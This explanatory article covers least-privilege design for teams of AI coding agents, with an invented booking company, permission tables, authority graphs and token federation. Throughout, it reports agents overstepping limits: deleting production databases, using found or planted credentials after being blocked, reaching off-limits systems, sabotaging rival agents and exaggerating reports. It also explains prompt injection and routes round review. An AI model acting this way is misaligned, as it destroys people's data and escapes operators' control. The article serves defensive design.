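# Least-privilege design for teams of AI agents that build and run software

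## What least privilege means for a team of software-building agents

Least privilege is the computer security rule that each part of a system gets only the access its job requires. Engineers have applied it to programs and human users for about fifty years. Software companies now have to apply it to AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. Early coding assistants only suggested the next few lines of code for a developer to accept or ignore. According to *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026), their successors often need to read and write source code, run commands, install packages, connect to the systems that build and release software and, in some companies, access the live service.

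One scale of agent autonomy runs from level 0 to level 5, and security changes most at levels 3 and 4. At level 3, an agent begins to run commands itself, so a flaw can damage the developer's machine or a build server. At level 4, people no longer approve individual steps. They see only the finished result, and by then a flaw may have reached shared systems.

### One feature request, from issue to release

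An invented company that sells booking software to small hotels can serve as an example. Six agents do most of its software work: a planning agent, which divides each task among the others, and agents for coding, review, migration, deployment and content. The team works with eight resources: a code repository, a build system, a package registry, a staging database, a production database, a hosting platform, a website content system and an email service.

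A hotel manager opens an issue (a public request in the code repository's tracker) asking for a waiting list for when the hotel is full. The planning agent reads the issue through a tool call, which is a request to run a command or use a service. The repository answers because the call carries a credential, a key, password or token that makes a service accept a request. Every credential has a scope, the set of operations and resources for which it is valid. The planning agent's credential can have a small scope, perhaps reading code and issues and writing comments.

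The coding agent then writes the code for the waiting list on a separate branch of the repository, downloads a library from the package registry, and has the build system run the tests. The review agent reads the change in the repository and the test results in the build system, and leaves comments, but it doesn't need to edit the code.

A waiting list needs a new table in the database. The migration agent writes a migration, a scripted change to the structure or contents of a database, and saves it in the repository. It runs the script first on the database in staging, the test copy of the system, and then on the one in production, the live system that customers use. The two databases have the same tables and accept the same commands. The credential determines which database a command runs on, and therefore whether the command is a harmless test or changes every hotel's bookings.

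The deployment agent fetches the finished build from the build system and deploys it to the hosting platform, again to staging before production. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes a coding agent with similar connections that should be able to read code and run tests without friction but must pass a gate before deploying. Finally, the content agent writes a help page in the website content system and announces the feature through the email service.

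Six agents and eight resources make 48 possible pairings, and this request used 13 of them. The planning agent used one resource, no agent used more than three, and only the migration agent needed access to the production database. If all six agents shared one administrator credential, they would also have access to the other 35 pairings, which the feature didn't require.

### The 1975 rule and the confused deputy

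The usual wording of the rule comes from *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975), which says that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Least privilege is one of the paper's eight design principles, and two of the others are also important in practice for agents.

One principle is that access should rest on permission, so that "the default situation is lack of access". If the booking company adds a payment service next month, all six agents start with no access to it. A list of forbidden actions would leave the new service open until somebody remembered to extend the list. The other principle, complete mediation, requires a check on every access to every object. A deployment agent that passed a check in the morning must pass another in the afternoon, because somebody may have withdrawn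 its permission in between. Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*, argue that agents need these principles, and that any extra right an agent receives for one action should lapse when the action ends.

A program can have suitable access and still use it for the wrong person. Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy* gives the classic example, a "nearly true" story from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler there kept usage statistics in a file in a system directory, so the staff had given it permission to write to any file in that directory. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one of them named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no right to write to that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system allowed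 the write and the billing information was lost.

Hardy traces the fault to a program that ran with "authority stemming from two sources" and had no way to mark which one a request relied on. Adding checks did not solve the problem well. The compiler could not refuse every file outside the user's own directory, because people had good reasons to send output elsewhere, and a special rule for the billing file would have left other sensitive files exposed. The last time Hardy wrote down the conditions for opening a file, they contained fourteen ands and ors. His remedy was the capability, a single token that both identifies a file and authorizes its holder to write there. A user without a token for the billing file cannot direct the compiler's output to it.

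Security engineers still use Hardy's term "confused deputy" for a component that is led into using its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. The booking company's planning agent could be one. Its repository credential comes from the company, but the text that steers it comes partly from whoever opened the issue. If the credential also covers private security reports, the agent can both read them and post on a public page, while the hotel manager can only post. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, observe that the person who asks, the agent that chooses the action, the software that holds the credential and the service that receives the request may all be separate parties. The service gets a valid credential but no information about who wanted the action.

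### Why agents strain these ideas

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) points out that an agent, unlike a phone app, has no fixed program to inspect when setting permissions, because the model puts the actions together after the task arrives. In the paper's example, an agent is told to post a comment on one numbered issue saying that the work is done. It needs permission only to open that issue and write in its comment box, but nobody could have specified this before the instruction came. A follow-up request to summarize the issue calls for different permissions, and by then the agent's working text includes material from the page that an outsider may have written.

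A company can avoid part of this problem by setting permissions for each job instead of each task. The coding agent then holds the permissions that coding tasks generally require, which are more than it needs for the waiting list alone.

Text from outsiders causes a harder problem called prompt injection, in which an agent mistakes something it reads for instructions. The text can be in an issue, a code comment, a package description or a tool's output. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 post by David C from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares it with SQL injection, an older attack in which a database runs data from a web form as a command. Programmers can stop SQL injection completely by passing the data in a form that the database will never execute. A language model doesn't separate data from instructions in this way, because it predicts the next token,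 a fragment of text, from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. David C therefore calls these models an "inherently confusable deputy" and thinks prompt injection may never have a complete cure.

Separating instructions from data is especially hard in software work. Jha and colleagues note that project documentation is full of legitimate instructions, such as the commands for installing a package, and an agent that ignored them all could not do its job. Training and filters lower the odds of a successful injection, but Christodorescu and colleagues point out that a guard that correctly refuses 99% of forbidden requests still lets 1% through. An attacker can usually try more than once. This is why David C emphasizes safeguards outside the model that constrain what the system can do.

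In practice, many agents start with far too much access for any of this to matter much. Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues (2026), in *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture*, describe how coding agents reverse the 1975 default of no access. Once installed, an agent inherits its user's files, credentials and network access, and then reads text from strangers as if it were harmless. The agent can therefore end up with effective authority (everything it can bring about, including through credentials it can find) that nobody decided to grant.

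Salomon, Shaked and Noga (2026), in *The Vulnerability With No CVE*, give an anonymized example from their work at a security firm. Three developers on one team had switched off their agents' approval prompts because the prompts interrupted work. The same environments contained credentials that gave access to production databases. During ordinary debugging, two of the agents deleted tables in production. The company lost no data because both were scratch tables that the developers had just made and meant to rebuild, but nothing in the setup distinguished scratch tables from important ones. This is a single anecdote, but it illustrates why a safeguard that annoys people tends not to last.

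### Honest mistakes and takeovers

An agent can cause harm by misjudging what to do, or because an outsider has taken it over through prompt injection or stolen credentials. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collects 487 records of incidents, weaknesses and demonstrations. Of these, 110 concern attacks or attempts in the wild, 92 of which did real harm. Another 92 concern failures without an attacker, 87 of which did real harm. The registry contains only disclosed cases, so it cannot be used to estimate failure rates. But it is good evidence against designing for attackers alone, since nearly half of the 184 records with real harm involved no attacker.

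Three of the best-known mistakes destroyed production databases. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, summarize them:

- In July 2025 an agent on the Replit platform deleted an application's production database during a declared freeze on changes.
- In February 2026 an agent working for DataTalks.Club ran a command that removes infrastructure, relying on an outdated record of what existed, and deleted the production database along with its automated snapshots.
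- In April 2026 an agent at PocketOS ran into a credential problem during a staging task, found a token in an unrelated file, and used it to delete the storage volume that held the production database and its backups.

Each time, the data was recovered from a layer the agent could not reach, such as the hosting provider's own backups. The lesson about permissions is clearest in the PocketOS case, where the task concerned staging but the token was valid for production.

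Smaller oversteps are common in tests. One test in *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) is a casual request to clean up a folder that holds two junk files, some project files and a backup of credentials. The agent should delete only the junk, but users rarely list what is off-limits, so it has to guess. *SNARE* (2026) reports that coding agents took unauthorized extra actions in 19.51% of harmless tasks, though its test scenarios adapt to draw out this behavior. A clear instruction helps a good deal. In an experiment reported in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), the agent Claude Code never overstepped when the prompt stated the permitted scope, but did so in 17.1% of cases when the researchers removed that statement. A company that relies on such a statement has to include it in every prompt.

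The theft of about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026 shows the other route. According to Hegelich and colleagues, the attackers first compromised one developer's machine. They then used an internal AI tool, which was allowed to run programs on other machines, to reach two more engineers and a deployment token, and finally reached the service that signs transfers.

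A service that receives a tool call cannot distinguish a mistaken agent from a hijacked one, but it can refuse the call without knowing which it is. If the PocketOS token had been valid for staging only, the provider would have rejected the deletion whether the cause was bad judgment or a planted instruction. At the booking company, a coding agent that cannot reach any production credential cannot delete a hotel's bookings. This limit shrinks the agent's blast radius, the systems and data it could harm, whether it is mistaken or hijacked.

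The two causes call for slightly different designs. A mistaken agent may never use a permission that it seldom needs, whereas an attacker will look for the most damaging one. David C therefore suggests judging an injection by the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. But an agent can also get around its limits without an attacker. Kaya and colleagues ran small language models on databases under restricted accounts and planted an administrator's credential in one table. In 24 of 4,032 trials (about 0.6%), the agent read that credential and used it while trying to finish its task, mostly after the database had refused a request.

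### Harm within the job's own permissions

Some agents need dangerous access to do their jobs. The migration agent must be able to change the production database, and the content agent must be able to email customers. Even with a correctly scoped credential, the content agent can send customers a wrong announcement.

Kaya and colleagues tested agents with database accounts that followed the vendors' advice on least privilege. In most of the systems, these accounts could not drop a table or empty it in one command, but they could delete rows. One task asked for a summary of support notes, one of which contained a planted instruction. The restricted accounts prevented all loss of original data on Valkey and Kafka. On four other systems, including PostgreSQL and MySQL, the loss hardly changed, and between a third and a little over half of it came from deletions that the planted instruction had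 requested. The researchers made this comparison after seeing their first results, and their models were small, so the exact shares may not carry over to stronger agents, but the mechanism will, because the accounts allowed those deletions.

Permissions that are harmless separately can also be harmful in combination. For example, an agent that may both read a secret and publish text can leak the secret. Christodorescu and colleagues sorted 11 real attacks on agents by the security principles they violated. Fewer than half violated least privilege, while most involved information flowing somewhere it should not have gone.

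Saltzer and Schroeder had another principle, separation of privilege, for access that a job does require. It holds that a lock needing two keys is safer than a lock needing one. The migration agent could write its script, and a separate program could check it and run it on production. David C suggests that if the remaining risk is more than the company can accept, the job may not suit a language model.

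## Working out what each agent needs and what it can actually reach

To apply least privilege to its agents, a company needs two lists for each agent, one of the access its job requires and one of everything it can actually reach. The company should then remove or guard any access that appears only on the second list.

The work goes in this order:

1. List each agent's tasks.
2. For each task, list the resources involved and the operations the agent performs on them.
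3. Write down the smallest set of grants that covers those operations, where a grant lets one agent perform one operation on one resource.
4. Trace what each agent can reach indirectly, starting from its grants.
5. Close or guard the routes that nobody intended, then trace again.

### The minimum grants

The booking company can sort operations into three kinds. Reading leaves a resource as it was. Changing makes an addition or edit that somebody can reverse. Destroying permanently removes or overwrites data. Destroying deserves a separate entry, though many services treat it as a kind of change, because an agent that edits things every day may never need to delete any.

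Six agents, eight resources and three operations make 144 possible grants. The company's work requires 19 of them. In the table, R stands for read, C for change and D for destroy.

| Agent | Code repository | Build system | Package registry | Staging database | Production database | Hosting platform | Website content | Email service | Grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | R | | | | | | | | 1 |
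| Coding | R C | R | | | | | | | 3 |
| Review | R | R | | | | | | | 2 |
| Migration | R C | | | R C D | R (structure only) | | | | 6 |
| Deployment | | R | R | | | R C | | | 4 |
| Content | | | | | | | R C (drafts) | C (drafts) | 3 |

Some of these entries are smaller than the waiting-list example would suggest, because a company can often redesign a step instead of granting access for it. In that example, the coding agent downloaded a library, but if the build system fetches libraries, the agent needs no access to the registry. The planning and review agents write comments, but an ordinary program can post them, so neither agent needs to change anything in the repository. The content agent prepares an announcement, and a person sends it.

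Access shrinks most on the production database. In the example, the migration agent ran its own script there. In the table, it can read only the database's structure, which is the names of its tables and columns, and not any bookings. Its script reaches production as a staged write, a change that the agent only proposes and a separate program checks and applies.

Of the 19 grants, 12 allow an agent to read, six allow it to make changes, and only one allows it to destroy anything, in staging.

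### Effective authority as a graph

The table covers only direct access. To find indirect access as well, the company can draw a graph whose points are the agents, the credentials, the ordinary programs that act on the agents' output, and the 24 combinations of resource and operation. An arrow runs from one point to another if the first can use or steer the second. An agent's effective authority is every operation it can reach by following arrows. Its blast radius is every resource it could harm through those operations, whether by changing, destroying or disclosing it.

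The 19 grants supply the first arrows. Three other kinds are easy to overlook:

- **Readable secrets.** An agent that can open a file containing a credential can reach everything in that credential's scope.
- **Shared caches.** Build systems keep downloaded and compiled files for reuse. An agent that can write to a cache can influence any later job that reads from it, including a release.
- **Automatic merges.** A repository can add a branch to the main version of the code as soon as certain conditions hold. Whoever writes the branch can then reach whatever the main version controls.

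Agents do follow such arrows without an attacker's help. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (Kanchi, 2026) describes a July 2026 disclosure by Anthropic. During security tests, Claude models reached real systems that they had been told were off-limits and compromised three outside organizations, because they mistakenly believed that anything they could access was part of the exercise.

### How one automatic merge reaches production

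The coding agent has three grants, and none of them concerns production. Suppose the company now adds two conveniences. The repository merges a branch automatically once the tests pass and the review agent approves, and the hosting platform deploys every new version of the main branch. The coding agent then has a route to the live service:

1. It writes code on a branch.
2. The build system runs the tests. These are in the same repository, so the coding agent can edit them too.
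3. The review agent reads the branch and approves it.
4. The repository merges the branch, and the hosting platform deploys the result.
5. The new code runs as part of the booking application, with the application's own credentials for the production database and the email service.

The application has to read, change and delete bookings, and it sends confirmation emails. The coding agent can therefore bring about five more operations: changing what runs on the hosting platform, sending email, and reading, changing and destroying production data. Its effective authority grows from three operations to eight, and its blast radius from the repository alone to four of the eight resources. The table of grants does not change, and the deployment agent, whose job is to control releases, is not involved.

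This route also shows that the table leaves out approvals. The review agent has only two grants, both for reading, yet its approval moves code into production. A company should list such approvals separately, along with what the approver relies on. Here the review agent relies almost entirely on material the coding agent wrote.

The company can't remove the route, because code has to reach customers, but it can require a decision that the coding agent can't make, such as a person's approval before the merge. It can also stop automatic deployment. The hosting provider Railway added an on/off switch for this in May 2026 (*Changelog #0288*, 2026). Developers can also check the switch to see whether the next change to the main branch will go live.

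### The PocketOS deletion

At PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, the overlooked access path was a secret that the agent could read. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the incident to April 24, 2026. The company's founder, Crane, gives the fullest account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

The coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging when it hit a credential mismatch. Without being asked to delete anything, it decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a block of storage at PocketOS's hosting provider, Railway. It searched for the token it needed and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created that token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses for the company's services. The agent used it to send Railway a single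 deletion request, which erased the volume and the production database on it in nine seconds.

Railway's interface required no confirmation. The backups were in the same volume and disappeared with it, and the newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. The next day was a Saturday, and rental firms had no record of the customers arriving to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

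When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and it listed the safety rules it had broken. Live Science cautions that a model generates such a reply from patterns in its training data and the conversation, so the reply is weak evidence about why the agent acted. It does confirm that the agent's instructions included the rules, which did not prevent the deletion.

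The intended authority was small. The agent was supposed to work on staging, and the token was supposed to manage domains. The effective authority covered every volume in the Railway account, because the agent could read the file containing the token, and the token was valid for deletions. PocketOS could have prevented this by either keeping the token where the agent couldn't read it or using a token with a smaller scope.

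### Crane's account and Railway's

Crane and Railway disagree about whether a smaller scope was available. Crane says Railway's tokens had no limits by operation, environment or resource, so "every token is effectively root" (an administrator account with full access). Crane also says nothing on the screen warned that a token for domains could delete volumes.

Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Railway offered narrower tokens than the one PocketOS had. An account token covers everything its owner can reach, a workspace token covers one workspace, and a project token covers one project and can be limited to a single environment, such as staging. PocketOS had an account token, the broadest kind. But Abdelwahab concedes that the process for creating tokens "didn't make it obvious which one to pick", and that the easiest path gave more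 access than the work required.

Railway is right that a token can be limited to one environment, but Crane has a point about limiting what it can do there. Railway's current documentation, *Public API*, still classifies the tokens that customers create in the dashboard by whether they cover an account, a workspace or an environment. *Project Token Can’t Rename Volumes*, a report by the customer 0xsikipon, notes that a project token can create and delete volumes but can't rename them. Crane wanted a token for managing domains, presumably those of the live service. The narrowest suitable choice would have been a project token for production, which would probably have allowed the same deletion.

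Railway does offer viewer and member levels of access to outside applications that connect through a user's login, for projects the user selects, according to its *Scopes & User Consent*. Supabase, a database host, has gone further with ordinary tokens. Firerun's *Supabase Scoped Access Tokens Reach GA, and MCP Now Honors Them* (2026) reports that a token can now allow either reading only or both reading and writing, separately for each capability, such as database or storage. Supabase's server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools and services, checks these limits on each tool call. But the tokens have no separate level for destructive actions.

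Some entries in the booking company's table will therefore match no available credential. For those, the company should record the smallest credential the service offers, including the unwanted access, and trace the agent's reach from there. Otherwise the table will understate what the agent can reach.

### Recovery and later changes

Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that Railway restored PocketOS's data within 30 minutes of Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, connecting with Crane. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reproduces Crane's April 27 message confirming the recovery. Railway keeps disaster backups at another site. Abdelwahab explains that the old deletion command had made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard, which helps explain why Crane thought they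 were lost.

A person had made a similar mistake eleven days before the agent did. In *Postgress volume lost*, the customer antjanlaban (2026) reported deleting one of two conflicting volumes through the same interface, then realizing it held the production data. A Railway employee replied that such deletions were immediate and permanent, while deletions in the dashboard could be undone for 48 hours. That difference was dangerous for people as well as agents.

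Railway has since applied the same 48-hour delay to deletions through the interface, and it now delays the deletion of backups too. Its guide *Back Up and Restore Postgres* still warns that wiping a volume deletes the volume's backups. In November 2026, Railway also let workspace administrators see and revoke every workspace token (*Changelog #0315*, 2026). Previously, only a token's creator could do either. Railway now logs when someone creates or revokes a token.

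This makes forgotten tokens easier to find, but it applies to workspace tokens, and the one at PocketOS was an account token. Railway's *Access groups* explains that a workspace token reaches every project, even if the company has divided its staff into groups that see only certain projects. Railway advises customers to treat such a token as administrator access.

### Permissions combined across several agents

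The PocketOS incident involved only one agent and one token. In a team, an agent can also act through other agents. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) proposes a way to calculate an agent's "effective autonomy", which includes its own actions and those of every agent it can influence, directly or through others.

The method first measures how far apart two actions are. The company arranges its resources in a tree, like folders within folders. The distance between actions $a$ and $b$ on different resources is

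$$d(a,b) = F \times 2^{-(2D+1)}$$

where $D$ is the depth of the smallest folder that contains both resources, with the top folder at depth 0, and $F$ is a factor from 1 to 2 that rises with the sensitivity of the resources. Suppose the booking company divides its tree at the top into test systems and live systems, and gives the production database the highest factor. The staging and production databases then have only the top folder in common, so their distance is 2 × 1/2 = 1. The hosting platform and the production database are both in the live folder, so their distance is 2 × 1/8 = 0.25.

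Parisel calls this distance a blast radius, although it measures how widely an agent's authority spreads, not how much damage a particular action would do. The company sets a budget for each agent and reviews any agent whose reachable actions are further apart than its budget allows. With the budget of 0.5 in Parisel's example, the migration agent needs a review because it has access to both databases.

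Next comes influence. One agent can influence another if it can write something that the other reads, or if the two can exchange messages. Parisel treats messages as running both ways, because even an agent that only receives tasks sends back results, and these could contain a prompt injection. The method keeps only the connections that span at least a chosen distance. Somebody must approve each of these, and the company then checks them for three dangerous combinations:

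- An agent that can approve access influences the agent that would use it.
- An agent that wants access influences the agent that approves it.
- Connected agents together reach two areas that the company wants to keep apart, such as finance and engineering.

The automatic merge is an example of the second combination, since the coding agent writes what the review agent reads before approving. Reviewing each agent alone would miss this, as Parisel's worked example of an invented company with ten agents shows. In two of its cases, both agents stay well under the budget, at about 0.22, but one has a route to an approval that it should not influence or exploit. In another case, an isolated agent exceeds the budget with its own permissions.

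The method can produce too many warnings. All the booking company's agents exchange messages with the planning agent. If the company keeps every connection, each agent can influence all the others, and the content agent counts as able to destroy the staging database. A higher threshold removes some of these connections, but Parisel leaves the company to choose the threshold and has not yet tested how many of the resulting warnings would be useful.

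The method can also miss ways one agent influences another if the company applies it only to language-model agents. At the booking company, the build system produces results from the coding agent's code, and the deployment agent reads those results. The company's table doesn't show this influence because it lists no agent as writing to the build system. The company has to include the build system and the merge rule in the graph, even though neither contains a model.

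### How many participants must agree

In *AuthorityLens*, Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest group of participants, human or AI, that can bring about a given outcome. They examined three coding agents (OpenAI's Codex, OpenCode and Google's Gemini CLI) in 13 configurations. Their list of 599 outcomes includes deleting a file outside the agent's workspace and reading a file of credentials.

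The names of the settings were poor guides to what the agents could do. Codex could produce 597 of the outcomes in its two modes with approvals and all 599 in its Full Access mode, but the share that the main agent could produce alone rose from 53% to 100%. OpenCode's planning mode blocks its main agent from editing files in the usual way, but the agent could still run commands and hand work to other agents. OpenCode could therefore produce the same 537 outcomes as in its normal mode, and a single agent was enough for each. Gemini CLI's planning mode removed the ability to run commands, and the number of outcomes fell from 552 to 76.

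Adding an agent can raise or lower the risk of a harmful change. If the booking company gives a second coding agent the same grants as the first, either one can push a harmful change alone. If a merge requires the new agent's approval, both agents have to fail on the same change before it is merged. You can't tell from an agent's job title what it can do alone. OpenCode's Explore agent, whose role is to look through code, could bring about all 537 outcomes by itself.

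A second participant is useful only if it actually checks. Chen and colleagues count each reviewer as a full participant regardless of how carefully it checks, and they note that people accept most of the permission prompts they see. Two agents that run on the same model and read the same planted text may well fail together, so the count is a best case.

*Conflux* (2026) uses a similar record of influence to allow an action only if everyone who influenced it has permission for it. If a hotel manager's issue influenced the coding agent, the agent could use only the permissions that it and the manager share. Parisel instead adds permissions together to find out what could go wrong. The guarantee in *Conflux* depends on an accurate record of who influenced what, and its tests with an agent covered only reading.

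### What an analysis in advance can miss

Any such analysis depends on a complete inventory. PocketOS could have drawn a careful graph and still left out the token, because nobody expected to find it in that file. Chen and colleagues note that missing a route makes their analysis underestimate what a system can do and overestimate how many participants must cooperate. Both errors make the system look safer than it is. A company should therefore search for credentials everywhere its agents can read, instead of relying on a list of those it remembers issuing.

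The picture also goes out of date, so Parisel recommends repeating the calculation whenever permissions, resources or approval rules change. A new merge rule counts as such a change even though it grants no new permissions. Parisel's model does not include time, so it cannot represent an approval that expires or a delay before a revoked permission stops working. Its distance measure also does not distinguish between kinds of operation, so reading a table's structure and deleting the table are zero apart if both concern the same database. This is why the booking company needs separate entries for reading, changing and destroying.

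An agent's permissions usually follow its role, but its assignments can change every hour. Kanchi studied this gap by giving two agents a release each to prepare on a shared build system. Each agent had permission to cancel the other's work, but its written assignment covered only its own. Kanchi ran each combination of conditions 52 times with each of three models. No agent interfered with the other when the list of suggested actions left out interference, although the tool was still available. When the list included interference and its payoff, and the agents were competing for a score, GLM-5 interfered in 18 runs, DeepSeek V3.2 in 48 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in all 52. Two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, never interfered in 100 runs across Kanchi's tests. They mostly cited harm or fairness, and less often the limits of their assignment.

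Kanchi argues that companies cannot match permissions to individual tasks at scale. The study doesn't test that claim, and one of its experiments suggests that the matching is easier when assignments are clear. In a simulated queue of security incidents, an ordinary program blocked each agent from acting on the other's incidents. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the other agent miss an avoidable deadline in 15 of 40 runs without the program and in none with it. Agents could still exaggerate the severity of their own incidents to get ahead in the queue, because the program let them change their own records. In a variant that used a language model as the checker, one such exaggeration made the other agent miss its deadline.

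## Giving each agent its own identity and short-lived credentials

The booking company's table lists 19 grants for six agents. A service can enforce them only if the credential on each request identifies the agent that sent it. The company must therefore decide whose credential each agent uses, how the agent gets it and how long it stays valid.

### Three ways for an agent to sign in

An agent can sign in with a person's login, a service account (an account for software) that all the agents share, or its own identity.

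| | A person's login | One shared service account | One identity per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company can scope | Usually only the person's access as a whole | One set of permissions for all six agents | Each agent's permissions |
| Whose name appears in the logs | The person's | The account's | The agent's |
| Who loses access when the company revokes it | The agent and the person | All six agents | One agent |

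A person's login is the easiest to set up, because an agent on a developer's laptop already has the developer's access. In *Your Agent Is Impersonating You*, Darinor (2026) describes a hypothetical agent that reads a web page containing a prompt injection and exports a customer list at 2 a.m. The security logs show an employee with legitimate access running a legitimate export, with no sign that an agent was involved.

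Running an agent under a person's login also makes it hard to respond when something goes wrong. If the booking company's migration agent uses the login of the engineer who administers the production database, it can delete bookings, even though its entry in the table allows it only to read the database's structure. To stop the agent, the company would have to lock out the engineer, who is probably the person most needed for the repair.

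A shared service account solves that problem, since the company can shut it off without locking out any staff. But it must have every permission that any agent needs. The 19 grants cover 13 different operations, because several agents read the same code and test results. With a shared account, each of the six agents can perform all 13, which makes 78 grants instead of 19. The planning agent, which should only read the repository, could then erase the staging database, and the logs would not show which agent did it.

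Reusing an account that already works is a natural shortcut under a deadline. *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account* (Bradshaw, 2026) describes a hypothetical team in a hurry that gives a purchasing agent an existing service account with broad permissions. Two weeks later, auditors find orders that broke company policy and changes to suppliers' bank details, and the team has to piece together what happened from chats and tool logs.

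Separate identities avoid these problems. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post from the US standards agency, recommends that each agent have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the person or system that operates it. With that tie, the company can trace a log entry for "the coding agent" to someone it can question. Bradshaw recommends naming a sponsor for each agent. The company should also log which run of the agent made a request, since two copies of the coding agent may be working at once.

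Six identities take more work to maintain than one, and they separate the agents' access only if the agents can't read each other's credentials. If all six run under one user account on one machine, the coding agent may be able to open the file that holds the deployment agent's token. So the company needs to run each agent in its own container, an isolated environment with its own files.

### The Kiro outage at Amazon

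In December 2025, part of Amazon Web Services (AWS) went down after engineers let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes to it. The Financial Times reported the outage in February 2026, and Amazon disputed the report the next day.

The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarizes a newspaper's account, which came from four people familiar with the matter. In mid-December, Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment" it was working on, and a system that customers used was interrupted for 13 hours. AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them and gave them the same permissions. The engineers didn't need a second person's approval for the changes, although AWS normally requires it. Employees also described a second outage involving another coding tool, Amazon Q Developer, and one senior employee called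 the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

Amazon replied that the cause was user error and that the involvement of AI tools was a coincidence. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, the company said the engineer had broader permissions than expected, making this "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue". By default, Kiro asks for authorization before it acts. Amazon blamed a misconfigured role (a named set of permissions) and said any developer tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same problem.

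Amazon also disputed the scale of the interruption. It said the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, a service that helps customers track their AWS spending, in one of 39 regions, and that it received no customer inquiries about it. It called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". But TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied in its statement that Kiro had deleted a production environment.

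The two accounts agree that the engineer had more access than the work required. If the newspaper is right that Kiro shared that access, the outage happened because the agent chose to delete the environment and its permissions allowed it to. Amazon is right that correct permissions would have prevented the outage whatever the agent chose. But that doesn't make the agent's choice a coincidence, because an engineer with the same role might never have thought of deleting a working system to fix it.

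With a separate identity, Kiro could have had fewer permissions than the engineer. But a company that misconfigures an engineer's role can also misconfigure an agent's, which is a reason to add a second safeguard, such as peer review. Kyler Middleton, a software engineer at the health technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that engineers shouldn't have that much access to production without peer review, whether or not they use AI. AWS has since made peer review mandatory for production access.

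### Signing in without a stored secret

A separate identity is much less useful if the agent authenticates with a permanent key stored in a file. *Back to the Future* notes that such a key works for anyone who has a copy, so it doesn't prove identity. Companies often leave copies in configuration files, notes and logs, where an agent can find them.

Identity federation removes the need for a stored key. One system confirms a program's identity, and another accepts that confirmation and issues the program a temporary credential. The usual standard is OpenID Connect, which also lets people sign in to one website with an account from another.

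The booking company's deployment agent runs as a job in the build system and needs access to the hosting platform. First, an administrator sets up a rule on the hosting platform, specifying which identity provider to trust, which jobs may sign in and what those jobs may do. Each deployment then goes as follows:

1. The build system starts the job, and the job requests an identity token from the build system's identity provider.
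2. The provider writes the job's details into a token and signs it with a private key. It takes the details from the build system's own records, so the agent can't choose them.
3. The job sends the token to the hosting platform.
4. The platform downloads the provider's public key and uses it to check the signature. It then compares the details in the token, known as claims, with the administrator's rule.
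5. If everything matches, the platform issues an access token that allows the job to read and deploy builds for the next hour.
6. The agent deploys the build. The access token expires, and the next job has to start again from the first step.

Federal guidance by Galluzzo and Regenscheid (2025), in *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse*, lists eight items that a token must contain. Six of them are particularly useful here:

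| Item | In the deployment job's token | What the check prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | The build system's identity provider | Sign-ins through a provider the company doesn't trust |
| Subject | The deployment job on the main branch | Sign-ins by other jobs |
| Audience | The hosting platform | Use of the token at a different service |
| Validity period | 2:00 to 2:10 p.m. | Use of an old token |
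| Token identifier | A number that occurs only once | A second use of the same token |
| Signature | Made with the provider's private key | Forged or altered tokens |

The security of this arrangement depends heavily on the rule about the subject. If the administrator allows any job from the company's repository to sign in, a job on the coding agent's own branch can obtain a deployment token, which gives the agent a route to production that doesn't appear in the company's table. The rule should specify the deployment job and the main branch, and the coding agent must not be able to change either without approval.

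The provider's signing key is another weak point, because anyone who steals it can forge a token for any job. *CISA and NIST Issue Guidance to Protect Cloud Identity Tokens* (Mascellino, 2026) describes an attack in which foreign actors used a consumer-account signing key that had been exposed by mistake. Business and government systems should have rejected tokens signed with that key, but their checks failed, and the attackers took more than 60,000 emails from one agency. Short token lifetimes would have helped little, since the attackers could forge new tokens at any time.

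Federation also doesn't show that an action is appropriate. Surapani and colleagues distinguish authentication, which establishes who is calling, from authorization, which determines whether the caller may perform a particular action. The deployment job's token can be valid even if a prompt injection caused the agent to deploy the wrong build.

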